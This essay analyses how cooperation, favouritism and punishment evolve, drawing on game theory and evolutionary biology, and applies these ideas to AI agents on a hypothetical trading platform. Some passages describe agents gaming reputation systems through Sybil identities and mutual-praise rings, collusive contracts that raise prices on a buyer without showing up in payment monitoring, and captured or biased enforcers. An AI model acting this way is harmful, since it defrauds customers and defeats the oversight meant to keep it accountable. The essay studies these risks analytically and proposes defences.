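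In simulations by Whitaker and colleagues, prejudice was lower when agents copied strategies from the whole population, and much lower when more than 80% of dealings were with outsiders. Once prejudice was universal, having more distinct populations helped to reverse it, but only if about 90% of dealings were with outsiders. With two populations, a 90/10 split produced more prejudice than an even one, and the prejudice started in the minority. Whitaker and colleagues suggest that autonomous machines could develop prejudice too, because the simulated agents needed very little intelligence to do so. But they set c/b at 0.7, meaning that a helper gives up 70% as much as the recipient gains, and they say that a lower ratio would produce less prejudice.

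### Two makers with separate records

The twenty agents on the trading platform can split through reputation as well. Suppose that:

- The platform pairs its twelve A agents and eight B agents at random for many rounds, with b = 3 and c = 1 as before.
- An agent knows a partner's record with probability 0.8 if they have the same maker and 0.2 if they do not.
- The record lists the partner's latest act towards A agents and its latest act towards B agents separately. Each agent looks only at the entry for its own maker, so A agents ignore how other A agents treat B agents.
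- Agents help unless they know of a bad entry, and refusing a partner with a bad entry does no harm to an agent's own record.
- The records contain no errors.

An agent that refuses to help a partner from its own maker saves 1 point but loses an average of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points at its next meeting with an agent from that maker. Refusing a partner from the other maker also saves 1 point, but the average later loss is only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points. Help is therefore stable within each maker's group but fails between the groups. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (2015) describes similar "hypocritical" players, who help where others are likely to observe them and defect elsewhere.

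Both groups earn the same as when agents favoured their own maker, but now the members have a reason to stay loyal. Before, an A agent that took help and gave none earned more than a loyal member's 1.16 points a round. Now it would earn only (11/19) × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 0.35.

The smaller group, B, gains more by starting the split, although it loses more once cooperation between the groups has collapsed. If everyone is helping everyone, an agent in A that stops helping B agents gains 0.4 points in 8 of every 19 rounds, or 0.17 points a round. An agent in B that stops helping A agents gains 0.25 points a round, because it meets agents from the other group more often.

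### What cheap identities make possible

If an agent can easily get a new name, it can shed a bad reputation as easily as it can avoid a partner's retaliation. This works because agents trust partners they know nothing about, and they have good reason to. Nowak and Sigmund report that wherever reputation can sustain cooperation, conditional helpers that trust strangers more outcompete those that trust them less. On the trading platform, an agent knows the records of only 20% of the other maker's agents and cannot tell a newcomer from an established agent whose record it has not seen. If it refused all unknown partners, it would turn away 80% of the other maker's agents.

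An operator can also create many false identities, an approach known in computer security as a Sybil attack. If a record shows only an agent's latest act, the agent can refuse a real partner and then restore its reputation by reporting that it helped another identity its operator controls. It can repeat this every round.

Real agents can do the same for each other by forming a ring whose members all report that the others behaved well. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* points out that gossip can be false and that people can use it strategically. Reputation can survive many false reports if they are spread evenly. By Glynatsi and colleagues' condition, with b = 3, c = 1 and no other errors, up to two thirds of all refusals could be taken for help. But a ring concentrates the false reports on its own members. If their refusals are always taken for help, they lose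 nothing by exploiting everyone outside the ring. Direct reciprocity can also hold the ring together, since a member that stops praising the others may lose their praise.

### Defences and their limits

Charging about 1.11 points for a new name deters defectors under direct reciprocity. The same charge also stops agents from taking a new name to escape a bad reputation, because refusing to help still saves them only 1 point.

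False identities are harder to deter with a charge, since the operator is charged for one only once and can use it in every round. An agent with a false partner gains 1 point a round, or 10 points over an average of ten rounds. The charge would have to exceed 10 points to deter it, which would take more than half of the 20 points an honest agent earns over the same period. If several agents shared the same false partner, the charge would need to be higher still. Charges also don't stop real agents from praising each other. Limiting how much praise each agent can give might help. *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation* (Samu, Számadó and Takács, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment with people that tested scarcity as a way to keep reputations credible. However, agents in a ring could still give all their allotted praise to each other.

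Shared records address the split between makers more directly. If agents knew 80% of all records, regardless of who made their partner, an agent that refused an outsider would lose 2.4 points instead of 0.6. Help would be stable across the platform as long as agents knew more than a third of the records. A single register would also prevent the disagreements that undermine the leading eight. But an error or a false report would reach everyone, and whoever runs the register could favour its own agents. Shared records can also support a harmful norm. If sellers' agents give a bad reputation to any seller that cuts its price, a register helps them maintain a cartel.

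Another defence is for agents to count a member's mistreatment of outsiders against it. Suppose the record shows an agent's latest act towards anyone, and agents still know 80% of the records for their own maker and 20% for the other. An A agent that refuses to help an outsider in good standing saves 1 point but loses an average of (11 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2)/19 × 3 ≈ 1.64 points in the next round. A B agent loses 1.26. Both do better to help, even though the two makers share no more information than before. The loss is smaller for agents from smaller makers. An agent from a maker with only five of the twenty agents would lose 0.98 points, so it would still gain by refusing.

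Agents would also have to know whether the outsider deserved to be refused, which is difficult when they know so few of the other maker's records. A maker also may not want its agents to apply this standard. As long as B agents help everyone, A agents earn more by refusing them. B agents could respond by holding all A agents responsible, as in Masuda's model, which would give A's maker a reason to discipline its own agents. But until it did, B agents would also refuse A agents that had always helped them.

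## What theory says about selection between groups

Reciprocity and reputation work by making help benefit the agent that gives it. Group selection can spread helping even when it never benefits the helper. The outcome depends on how much the groups differ. Competition between groups can also favor hostility to outsiders.

### The Price equation

Suppose twenty agents, half of them helpers, are split into two teams of ten. Agents play the donation game only with teammates, with b = 3 and c = 1, and each then leaves copies in proportion to 2 plus its average points. In a team with i helpers, a helper averages 3(i − 1)/9 − 1 points and a refuser averages 3i/9. A refuser therefore always averages 4/3 points more than a helper on the same team, but both types earn more in a team with more helpers.

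An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s separates these two effects. In the form for groups that Gardner (2020) gives in *Price's equation made clear*, selection changes the average of a trait by

Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)].

- **z** is an agent's trait, here 1 if it helps and 0 if it refuses, so the average of z is the share of helpers.
- **w** is an agent's fitness, the number of copies it leaves divided by the population average.
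- **Z** and **W** are the averages of z and w within a team.
- **Cov(W, Z)** is the covariance across teams. It is positive if teams with more helpers leave more copies.
- **E[Cov(w, z)]** is the covariance inside each team, averaged over the teams. It is negative here because refusers leave more copies than their teammates.

The full equation adds a term, E(wΔz), for any difference Δz between an agent and its copies. It is zero if copying is exact. The result for the two teams depends on how the ten helpers are divided:

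| Helpers in each team | Between teams | Within teams | Share of helpers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | −0.111 | 38.9% |
| 8 and 2 | +0.060 | −0.071 | 48.9% |
| 9 and 1 | +0.107 | −0.040 | 56.7% |

In the last row, the share of helpers falls inside both teams, from 90% to 87% in one and from 10% to 5% in the other. Their overall share still rises, because the team with nine helpers leaves 38 copies for every 22 that the other team leaves. This rise can't last long, because refusers will eventually take over the better team too. For helpers to persist, some process has to keep making the groups different from each other.

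### The Traulsen-Nowak condition

In 2006 Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak published a model in which groups stay different because they split. There are m groups of at most n members, and agents help only members of their own group. At each step one agent reproduces, with a chance proportional to its payoff. When a group is full, it usually loses a random member to make room, but with a small probability q it splits in two and a random group dies out.

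A single helper that appears in a population of refusers has to take over its own group, and its group then has to take over the population. Splits are so rare that each group consists entirely of helpers or entirely of refusers by the time one happens. If payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, by a factor s, the two probabilities are approximately:

- Taking over the group: (1/n) × [1 − (s/2)((n − 1)c + b)]
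- Taking over all the groups from there: (1/m) × [1 + (s/2)(m − 1)(b − c)]

A newcomer whose behaviour had no effect on payoffs would take over with probability 1/(nm). Selection favours the helper if its own probability is higher, which requires (m − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c + b, or

b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2).

With many groups, this is close to the better-known version, b/c > 1 + n/m. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, give both the exact result and the simplification. The difference matters when there are few groups:

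| Groups | Members in each | 1 + n/m | 1 + n/(m − 2) | Does selection favour help if b/c = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 2.67 | 3.50 | Only by the simplified condition |
| 6 | 20 | 4.33 | 6.00 | No |
| 60 | 100 | 2.67 | 2.72 | Yes |
| 60 | 200 | 4.33 | 4.45 | No |

Small groups favour helping because a helper has fewer refusers to displace. With only two groups, no ratio of b to c is high enough for selection to favour helping. Even where selection does favour it, a single helper will probably fail to take over the population. Among 60 groups of 100, its chance is only slightly better than 1 in 6,000.

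Migration makes the condition harder to meet because it mixes the groups. If each new agent moves to another group with probability λ, the simplified condition becomes b/c > 1 + n/m + λ/q. With 60 groups of 100 agents and b/c = 3, selection stops favouring helping once λ exceeds about 0.3q.

However, Pichugin (2015) notes that rare migration can favour cooperation, because groups of cooperators are more productive and so send out more migrants. Helpers can also protect themselves by making their help conditional. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) analyses repeated public goods games and concludes that contingent altruism can spread even when it starts out rare, at realistic group sizes and migration rates.

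### Is it only kin selection?

Kin selection rests on W. D. Hamilton's 1964 rule that helping spreads if rb > c, where b is the recipient's benefit, c is the helper's loss, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is roughly how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to share the helper's genes. Nowak treats group selection as a separate mechanism, but Lehmann and colleagues derived Traulsen and Nowak's condition from kin selection alone. Splits and migration are so rare in Traulsen and Nowak's model that all members of a group descend from one ancestor by the time groups compete, so r is 1.

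Gardner explains that group selection and kin selection are two ways of dividing up the same covariance. Group selection divides it into effects between and within groups, while kin selection divides it into the effects of an individual's own trait and those of its partners' traits. On this view, the decades-long debate between the two approaches was "largely over nothing".

Critics object to the rule itself as well as to the equivalence. In 2010 Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson questioned the value of inclusive fitness, Hamilton's measure of how an individual affects its own reproduction and that of its relatives. One reply had 137 signatories (Woodford, 2019, *Evaluating inclusive fitness*). In 2015 Nowak and Allen repeated that the concept was of limited use for understanding social behaviour (*Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution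 of Eusociality*). Queller, Rong and Liao answered that the 2010 model neither refuted kin selection nor offered new insights (*Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, 2015).

*The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (van Veelen, 2020) raises a more specific objection. Hamilton's rule always works if one agent's help makes the same difference however many others help. But if a job gets done only when at least three agents help, an agent's help makes no difference in some groups and a large difference in others. No meaningful b and c then make the rule hold in every case. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) instead offers a family of rules, one for each way that fitness can depend on behaviour, with the classical rule as a simple case.

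Most of the literature takes a position between full equivalence and none. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 94 studies, 68 of which discussed whether the approaches are equivalent. Of those 68, 12 accepted equivalence without qualification, 3 rejected it, 39 concluded that it depends on the case, and 14 accepted that the mathematics is equivalent but not that the explanations are.

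The two approaches agree for agents that are exact copies of one model. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) quotes Hamilton as setting relatedness at "unity for clonal individuals", which reduces his rule to b > c. The group calculation gives the same condition if a maker installs a helpful model in all its agents at once. The helper then does not have to take over its own group, so only the second probability matters, and it exceeds 1/m whenever b > c.

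The dispute still draws attention to conditions that are easy to overlook:

- **Copies have to behave alike.** Prompts, memory and further training can make one copy help and another refuse. With b/c = 3, relatedness in the behaviour itself has to stay above 1/3.
- **Resemblance is not descent.** Van Veelen points out that people who seek each other out because they share an idea are not like kin, who share it because they inherited it from the same source. Two makers' models may likewise both be helpful without a common origin, and an update to one would then leave the other unchanged.
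- **Copies may compete with each other.** Lehmann and colleagues note that when relatives compete for the same local resources, this can cancel part or all of the benefit of helping. If two copies serve the same pool of customers, what one gains may come from the other.

Neither approach implies that a copy wants to help other copies. Relatedness helps predict which behaviour will spread, but only if the benefits of help affect which models get copied.

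### Why hostility can come with the help

Parochial altruism combines sacrifice for one's own group with hostility to other groups. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) asked how these two traits could evolve when each puts the individual at a disadvantage. Each agent in their simulation is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant of outsiders. Altruists give up some of their own payoff to help their group, and parochial agents miss out on trade with other groups.

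*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) describes a simulation that starts with 20 groups of 26 agents, all tolerant and selfish. When two groups meet, the chance of hostility is 1 minus the product of their shares of tolerant agents, so two groups that are each 80% tolerant have a 36% chance of hostility. The chance that hostility leads to war equals the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists. If these are 60% and 20%, the chance of war is 40%. The group with more parochial altruists then has a 70% chance of winning, and otherwise the war is a draw. Parochial altruists on both sides risk death whatever the result.

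In Choi and Bowles's model, neither altruism nor hostility toward outsiders could survive alone under the conditions they thought likely for early humans, but the two could evolve together. Populations came to be dominated by either selfish traders or parochial altruists, and war in only 10% to 20% of encounters was enough to keep parochial altruists dominant. Altruists who tolerated outsiders stayed rare in both cases. However, the model partly assumes the connection between altruism and hostility, because only parochial altruists fight in it.

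Julián García and Jeroen van den Bergh also studied how selection at several levels could produce parochial altruism, in a 2011 paper. The basic incentive does not require war. Suppose m equal groups grow according to how their payoffs compare with the average, and a member of one group gives up h to make another group lose d. Its own group loses h, while the average group loses (h + d)/m. The attacker's group gains ground if

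(h + d)/m > h, which simplifies to d > (m − 1)h.

With six groups, the harm has to be more than five times the attacker's own loss, while with two groups it only has to exceed that loss. In Gardner's kin-selection account of the same idea, relatedness can be negative when an individual is less similar to its partner than to a random member of the population, and this is the basis of the theory of spite. Helping an outsider, by contrast, always sets the helper's group back, because the group loses c while a rival gains b.

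### Tags

Agents that favour their own group need a way to recognise it. A 2001 simulation by Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod showed that an arbitrary tag could be enough. Each of the 100 agents had a tag, which was a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. An agent helped any partner whose tag differed from its own by no more than its tolerance. Agents copied the tags and tolerances of others that earned more, with some random changes. They ended up helping in almost three quarters of their meetings, even though they didn't remember past partners or know their reputations.

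Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt soon pointed out that tolerance in the model could not fall below zero, so an agent always had to help a partner with exactly the same tag. When they let agents refuse such partners, cooperation no longer evolved. Assuming that identical agents must help each other is unrealistic for most organisms, but it could hold for AI agents if a developer programmed every copy to help the others.

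In 2006 Ross Hammond and Axelrod gave agents more freedom, with one rule for helping neighbours of the same colour and another for helping the rest. The agents came in four colours and lived on a grid. Helping lowered an agent's chance of reproducing by one percentage point and raised its neighbour's by three. Offspring appeared next to their parents and usually inherited their colour and rules. About three quarters of the agents ended up helping only their own colour, compared with the quarter expected by chance. Neighbours of the same colour were often relatives, so colour was a rough guide to who would help back.

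A tag stops being a good guide once agents can fake it. Suppose partners meet at random. A share H of the population carries a tag and helps everyone else who has it, a share F carries it but never helps, and the rest have no tag. The average payoffs are:

- Helpers: bH − c(H + F)
- Fakers: bH
- Agents without the tag: 0

Fakers always do better than helpers. With b = 3 and c = 1, helpers do worse than agents without the tag once there are more than two fakers per helper. A platform can prevent forgery by having makers cryptographically sign their agents' identities. But a signature only proves who made an agent, so a signed agent may still not help.

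### When repeated meetings and group competition combine

A 2024 paper in *Nature* modeled how direct reciprocity works alongside competition between groups. The models had 40 groups of 24 agents, and 8 or 16 agents in each group moved every generation. Agents could choose how much to give, unlike in the all-or-nothing donation game, and the partner received double that amount.

Repeated meetings alone did not sustain cooperation. Agents first evolved to reciprocate generously, but "ambiguous" reciprocators could then spread. These agents give a little more than a stingy partner gave them and a little less than a generous one did, which moves exchanges towards a middling level of giving. Agents that always give less than they received then replaced the ambiguous reciprocators, and cooperation collapsed. Excluding ambiguous strategies preserved cooperation, but the researchers saw no biological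 reason to exclude them.

Group competition alone supported cooperation only when migration was relatively low and happened before agents played, and when the richer group nearly always won contests between groups. Agents who moved after playing took their gains to other groups. Successful groups also tended to end up competing with their own equally cooperative descendants.

Combining repeated meetings with competition between groups produced high cooperation in many settings where neither worked alone. Differences between groups accounted for only about 4% to 7% of the variation in strategies, but that was enough for group competition to stabilise the generous reciprocity that repeated meetings had produced. With outsiders, agents opened with small gifts and returned less than they received. In an experiment with two groups in Papua New Guinea, people likewise gave more at the start to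 members of their own group and responded to them more generously.

Zhang and Perc (2016), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, had already found that conditional strategies can stabilise cooperation when groups also fight. The dominant strategy was hard to exploit within its group but could reach full contribution when groups competed. These results suggest that cooperation may be best supported by combining conditional strategies with competition between groups, which also produces an in-group. However, the *Nature* models dealt with evolved strategies, and designers of AI agents can write a different rule for outsiders.

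### What carries over to AI

The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three requirements for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some variants must do better than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. None of these requires genes. AI agents can meet all three, but what counts as a group and as reproduction depends on the case:

| Group | How it reproduces | What resembles biology | What does not |
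|---|---|---|---|
| A team of agents | The operator copies the best-performing team | Teams succeed or fail together | The operator can also reward or copy single agents |
| A product | Users switch to it | Better products gain market share | Users may switch because of price or advertising |
| A model family | Developers build new versions from old ones | New versions inherit much of the old one's behaviour | Retraining can change many traits at once |

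Among AI agents, the team is the closest match to the group in models of group selection. If an operator copies the best teams whole, agents that help their teammates can spread even if they score worse than selfish teammates. If the operator copies the best individuals instead, it selects for agents that refuse to help. Moving agents between teams acts like migration and makes the teams more alike. Researchers have applied this kind of selection to the rewards used to train agents and to the strategies of language-model agents.

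The Traulsen-Nowak condition fits product competition less well, because it assumes that behaviour spreads from one agent to the next within a group, while a maker can update millions of agents overnight. In that case, the maker is better treated as the individual under selection. The maker also decides what to copy from a rival, and can copy it without any agent moving between groups.

A market with few makers does little to favor helpful agents that have to spread one at a time. The twenty agents on the trading platform come from just two makers, so the Traulsen-Nowak condition can never hold there. But hostility is most advantageous when there are few rivals. If users compare two makers' agents, each maker gains ground from anything that hurts the other's agents more than its own.

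Retraining also makes the transmission term, E(wΔz), important. A developer can find favouritism in a successful model and train it out of the next version, so the trait may disappear even while selection favours it. Retraining can also introduce favouritism by accident, when nobody selected for it. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* notes that the Price equation is purely descriptive. It can divide such a change into selection and transmission after the fact, but it cannot predict what retraining will do.

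An AI agent's fitness depends on whatever gets it copied, which may not be what its principal wants. A team that raises its score by overcharging customers is copied as readily as one that raises it by working better, unless the operator measures the difference. Ranking teams against each other also rewards them for sabotaging each other. An operator can remove that incentive by keeping every team that meets a fixed standard, because hurting another team then doesn't improve a team's own chance of being copied.

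## What theory says about rules and enforcement

Reciprocity, reputation and group selection can sustain cooperation only when the benefit of help, b, is large enough compared with what the helper gives up, c. Enforcement has no such requirement, so it can sustain cooperation where the other three mechanisms fail, but it can also sustain rules that help nobody.

### When a fine is enough

Suppose a platform requires agents to do something that costs them c. If an agent does not comply, the platform detects this with probability p and charges a fine f. Breaking the rule saves c and loses pf on average, so complying is better if

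pf > c.

With c = 1 and p = 0.25, the fine has to exceed 4 points. If the platform also fines compliant agents by mistake with probability e, complying reduces the chance of a fine by only p − e, and the condition becomes (p − e)f > c. With e = 0.05, the fine has to exceed 5 points, and compliant agents lose about 0.25 points a round to mistaken fines.

The platform also has to be able to collect the fine. An agent that can abandon its account loses at most what the account holds, so the platform needs a deposit as large as the fine. If the platform detects only one breach in ten, the deposit has to exceed 10 points, half of what an honest agent earns over an average of ten rounds when everyone helps.

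Because b does not appear in the condition, a fine that gets agents to help each other would also get sellers to keep their prices high, or get agents to perform a pointless task, if complying cost them the same. Boyd and Richerson (1992) make this point in the title of *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

Agents can sustain a harmful rule even without a platform to enforce it. Suppose twenty agents follow a rule that each must destroy 1 of its own points every round. Each agent fines anyone who breaks the rule and anyone who fails to impose a required fine. A fine takes 0.5 points from its target and 0.1 from the agent imposing it. An agent that stops destroying points saves 1 and loses 19 × 0.5 = 9.5. An agent that doesn't fine the rule-breaker saves 0.1 and loses at least 18 × 0.5 = 9. All twenty would be better off without the rule, but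 none can gain by abandoning it alone. Trained agents can also learn to enforce pointless rules.

### Who pays for punishment

That example assumes that everyone is already willing to punish. But Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that second-order free riders, who cooperate but leave the punishing to others, can exploit those who punish. Punishing the free riders as well creates the same problem one level up, because somebody has to do that punishing too. And while everyone obeys the rule, nobody can tell who is willing to punish. People who are unwilling can therefore become common by chance, which makes it safe to break the rule.

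A shared fund for punishment, which members pay into before the game starts, makes unwilling punishers visible. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, compared such a fund with punishment by individuals. In their main example, five players can each contribute 1 point, which triples and goes to the other four in equal shares. Paying into the fund costs 0.7 points, and each payer adds 0.7 to the fine on every free rider. Players can also stay out of the game and earn 1 point. If the other four players contribute and pay into the fund, the fifth earns:

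| Fifth player's choice | Fund fines only free riders | Fund also fines those who do not pay into it |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute and pay into the fund | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contribute only | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Do neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stay out | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the fund fines only free riders, members do best to contribute but let others pay for the fund. In the long run, only a seventh of the population pays into it. If the fund also fines members who do not pay into it, the whole population ends up paying.

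Individual punishment did better without fines for second-order free riders. Players who punished at their own expense made up about 94% of a population of 100, although cooperation sometimes collapsed and had to recover. When the two systems competed, individual punishers won if second-order free riders went unpunished, and the fund won if they were punished. The fund was more stable, but its members earned 1.3 points each, compared with 2 under individual punishment when everyone contributed, because they had to pay into it even when there was nobody to punish.

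Neither system evolved unless players could stay out of the game. When everyone defects, players do better by staying out. Once most players have left, small groups of contributors can do well and establish punishment. An AI platform can avoid the difficulty of getting punishment started by setting a rule from the start and charging a fee on every transaction to fund enforcement. But Sigmund and colleagues leave open who would supervise the enforcer.

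### Choosing a group with sanctions

People may choose to submit to punishment if they see that it works. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment with seven groups of twelve people. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose whether to play with or without sanctions. Each then divided 20 tokens between themselves and a common project, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally among everyone who had made the same choice. All participants received another 20 tokens, and those playing with sanctions could spend each one to either add one token to another participant's earnings or take away three.

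| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing this option, first round | 37% | 63% |
| Share choosing this option, last round | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings, first round | 39.2 | 44.3 |
| Average earnings, last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

Sanctions were a poor choice at first, because participants paid to punish each other before contributions had risen. By the end, participants with sanctions earned close to 52 tokens, the amount possible when everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes. Only about 22% of high contributors punished low contributors, so a minority of punishers was enough to keep contributions high.

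In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings was not statistically significant. The prices of punishment and reward were the same in all seven laboratories, so the replication does not show how expensive sanctions can become before people avoid them.

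Sanctions spread in this experiment because people moved to the more successful group, much as users might move to a platform with better rules. But the groups' choices did not affect anyone outside them. A group that used sanctions to maintain a cartel would also earn more and attract members.

### When cooperators are punished

Punishment can also hurt people who contribute. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), 1,120 students in 16 cities played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. In one version, after seeing everyone's contributions, players could spend a token to take three from another member.

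In some cities, students punished only those who contributed less than they did, while in others they punished equal or higher contributors just as harshly. Boston students contributed 18 tokens on average when they could punish and 9.3 when they could not. Athens students contributed 5.7 with punishment and 6.4 without it. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and had no significant effect in the other five. Students contributed less in cities where they punished equal or higher contributors more.

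Revenge was one likely reason students punished cooperators. Those who had lost tokens to punishment in one round punished more cooperators in the next, although they did not know who had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that students may have punished strangers more readily in societies that distinguish sharply between insiders and outsiders. Students punished cooperators more in countries with a weak rule of law and greater tolerance of tax evasion and benefit fraud, though this does not prove that either caused the punishment.

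Language-model agents can have a financial reason to punish cooperators, even if revenge doesn't motivate them. For example, when a seller's agent cooperates with customers by offering them a lower price, competing agents that have the power to fine it have an incentive to do so.

### Mediators

Software agents can also make commitments before they act. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable party that offers to play on agents' behalf and follows a plan fixed in advance. The mediator cannot force agents to use it.

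In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player that delegates alone. With the payoffs from *CoopEval*, where two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, a player earns:

| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates directly | Partner defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate directly** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
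| **Defect directly** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than playing directly, and it is better if the partner delegates too. Two players can therefore cooperate in a single round without trusting each other, as long as they trust the mediator. But if both defect directly, neither gains by delegating alone, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

A mediator can also make favouritism stable. Suppose maker A runs a mediator for its twelve agents on the trading platform, and the mediator helps only when both partners have delegated to it. Each A agent earns 1.16 points a round, the same as when agents helped only their own maker's agents without a mediator. In that earlier case, an A agent could earn more by taking help and giving none, but an A agent that stops delegating to the mediator gets no help from the others and loses all 1.16 points.

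### Contracts

A contract changes the players' payoffs by requiring payments between them that depend on what they do. In the same prisoner's dilemma, suppose a player who defects must pay the other 1.5 points. If both defect, the payments cancel. If the other player cooperates, a player earns 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If the other player defects, it earns 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 point would have the same effect, which matches the fine condition when detection is certain.

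Contracts can also make new outcomes possible. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which one player can earn either 1 point for itself or 10 points for the other player. If the other player promises to pay 5 in return, both can end up with 5. But in 2005 Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player can make them alone. Later designs have therefore required the other side's consent or let players build up their promises in steps. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), for example, agents propose contracts and any agent can veto them.

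Language-model agents can negotiate their own contracts. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), two agents talk before a game starts, and if they agree, a language model acting as judge turns the terms into a structured contract. In another version, the conversation itself serves as the contract, which lets the researchers study what happens when the terms are vague or incomplete.

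Tewolde and colleagues prove that a mediator or contract can sustain any combination of actions that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. In their tests with language models, mediators and contracts produced the most cooperation. But the theorem's conditions concern only the players, so it also covers agreements that harm outsiders.

### A contract at a third agent's expense

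Suppose agents X and Y sell the same product, and agent Z buys four units of it, each worth 5 points to Z. Each seller charges either 2 or 3 points per unit and has no expenses. Z buys from the cheaper seller, or two units from each if the prices are equal. X and Y then sign a contract under which a seller that charges the low price pays the other 5 points. The payoffs to X, Y and Z, in that order, are:

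| X's price, Y's price | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | 6, 6, 8 | 6, 6, 8 |
| High, low | 0, 8, 12 | 5, 3, 12 |
| Low, high | 8, 0, 12 | 3, 5, 12 |
| Low, low | 4, 4, 12 | 4, 4, 12 |

Without the contract, each seller does better by charging the low price, whatever the other charges, so X and Y earn 4 each and Z gets 12. With the contract, each does better by charging the high price, so the sellers' joint payoff rises from 8 to 12 and Z's falls from 12 to 8.

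Unlike a cartel based on reciprocity, this works even if the sellers never meet again. Neither seller ever pays the other, because both charge the high price, so someone who monitored only payments between the agents would see nothing unusual.

The three payoffs always add up to 20, so the sellers can gain only what Z loses. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) studies similar situations, in which forming a team against the other players can itself be a social dilemma, and uses contracts to solve it. From the sellers' point of view, the contract solves a prisoner's dilemma.

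Agents can harm outsiders without setting prices. *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* notes that groups of agents often affect one another through shared resources. If one group uses enough of a resource, another may be unable to carry out its plan at the lowest cost.

### Capturing the enforcer

An enforcer may also join a coalition. Suppose it catches half of all breaches and fines the offender 4 points each time, while complying costs 1 point. Agents should comply, because breaking the rule loses them 2 points on average. But if the enforcer lets the offenders it catches off for a bribe of 1.5 points, breaking the rule loses them only 0.75 points on average. With twenty agents breaking the rule, the enforcer collects an average of 15 points a round. If it can also fine innocent agents, it can demand almost 4 points from everyone, and raising the maximum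 fine lets it demand larger bribes.

In *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, Muthukrishna (2018) describes bribery as cooperation between two people that undermines cooperation in a larger group. Nepotism and favours between friends do the same. In an experiment published in 2017, Muthukrishna and three colleagues had 274 people in Canada play a public goods game in groups of four to seven. In each round, one player was the leader and could use taxes to punish the others. In the bribery version, players could also offer the leader points, and the leader could accept each player's offer, punish that player or do nothing.

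Allowing bribery reduced contributions by 25%. Leaders were about twice as likely to accept bribes if each tax point they spent on punishment took three points from the punished player instead of one. When contributions brought a low return, these stronger leaders raised contributions in the game without bribery but lowered them when bribery was allowed. One reason is that a small bribe from every player can be worth more to a leader than a share of the public good.

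Showing players what the leader did had mixed results. It raised contributions when leaders were strong or contributions brought a high return, though they stayed lower than in games without bribery. When leaders were weak and returns were low, showing everything the leader did made no difference, and showing only the leader's own contribution lowered contributions further. Muthukrishna explains that transparency can teach people that everyone takes bribes. This was a laboratory game with mostly young participants, so the size of these effects may not carry over to AI agents.

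An enforcer can also be partial without a bribe. Suppose a platform requires all agents to help their partners and fines refusals 4 points. Its enforcer runs on maker A's model and catches only a tenth of cases in which an A agent refuses a B agent, but half of all other refusals. Refusing saves an agent 1 point, and the expected fine is 0.4 points when an A agent refuses a B agent and 2 points otherwise. The A agents therefore help only each other, while the B agents help everyone. After fines, an A agent earns about 2.25 points a round and a B agent 0.11, compared with 2 each under an impartial enforcer.

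### Independent enforcers

Frequently replacing the enforcer may not prevent capture. In the bribery experiment, contributions fell even though a new leader was chosen at random every round. Removing the enforcer's discretion is more promising. Tewolde and colleagues study public mediators, meaning that players know in advance what the mediator will do in every situation. Because such a mediator follows a fixed program, it has no discretion to accept a bribe.

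But somebody has to choose the program. In *CoopEval*, agents propose mediators and contracts and then vote on them. If the twenty agents on the trading platform did this, A's twelve could outvote B's eight and pick a mediator that favoured them. Contracts in ordinary language also bring back discretion, because a person or model has to interpret them. A platform could use a judge from a maker with no agents in the dispute, although this is harder if most agents run on a few similar models.

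### A say for outsiders

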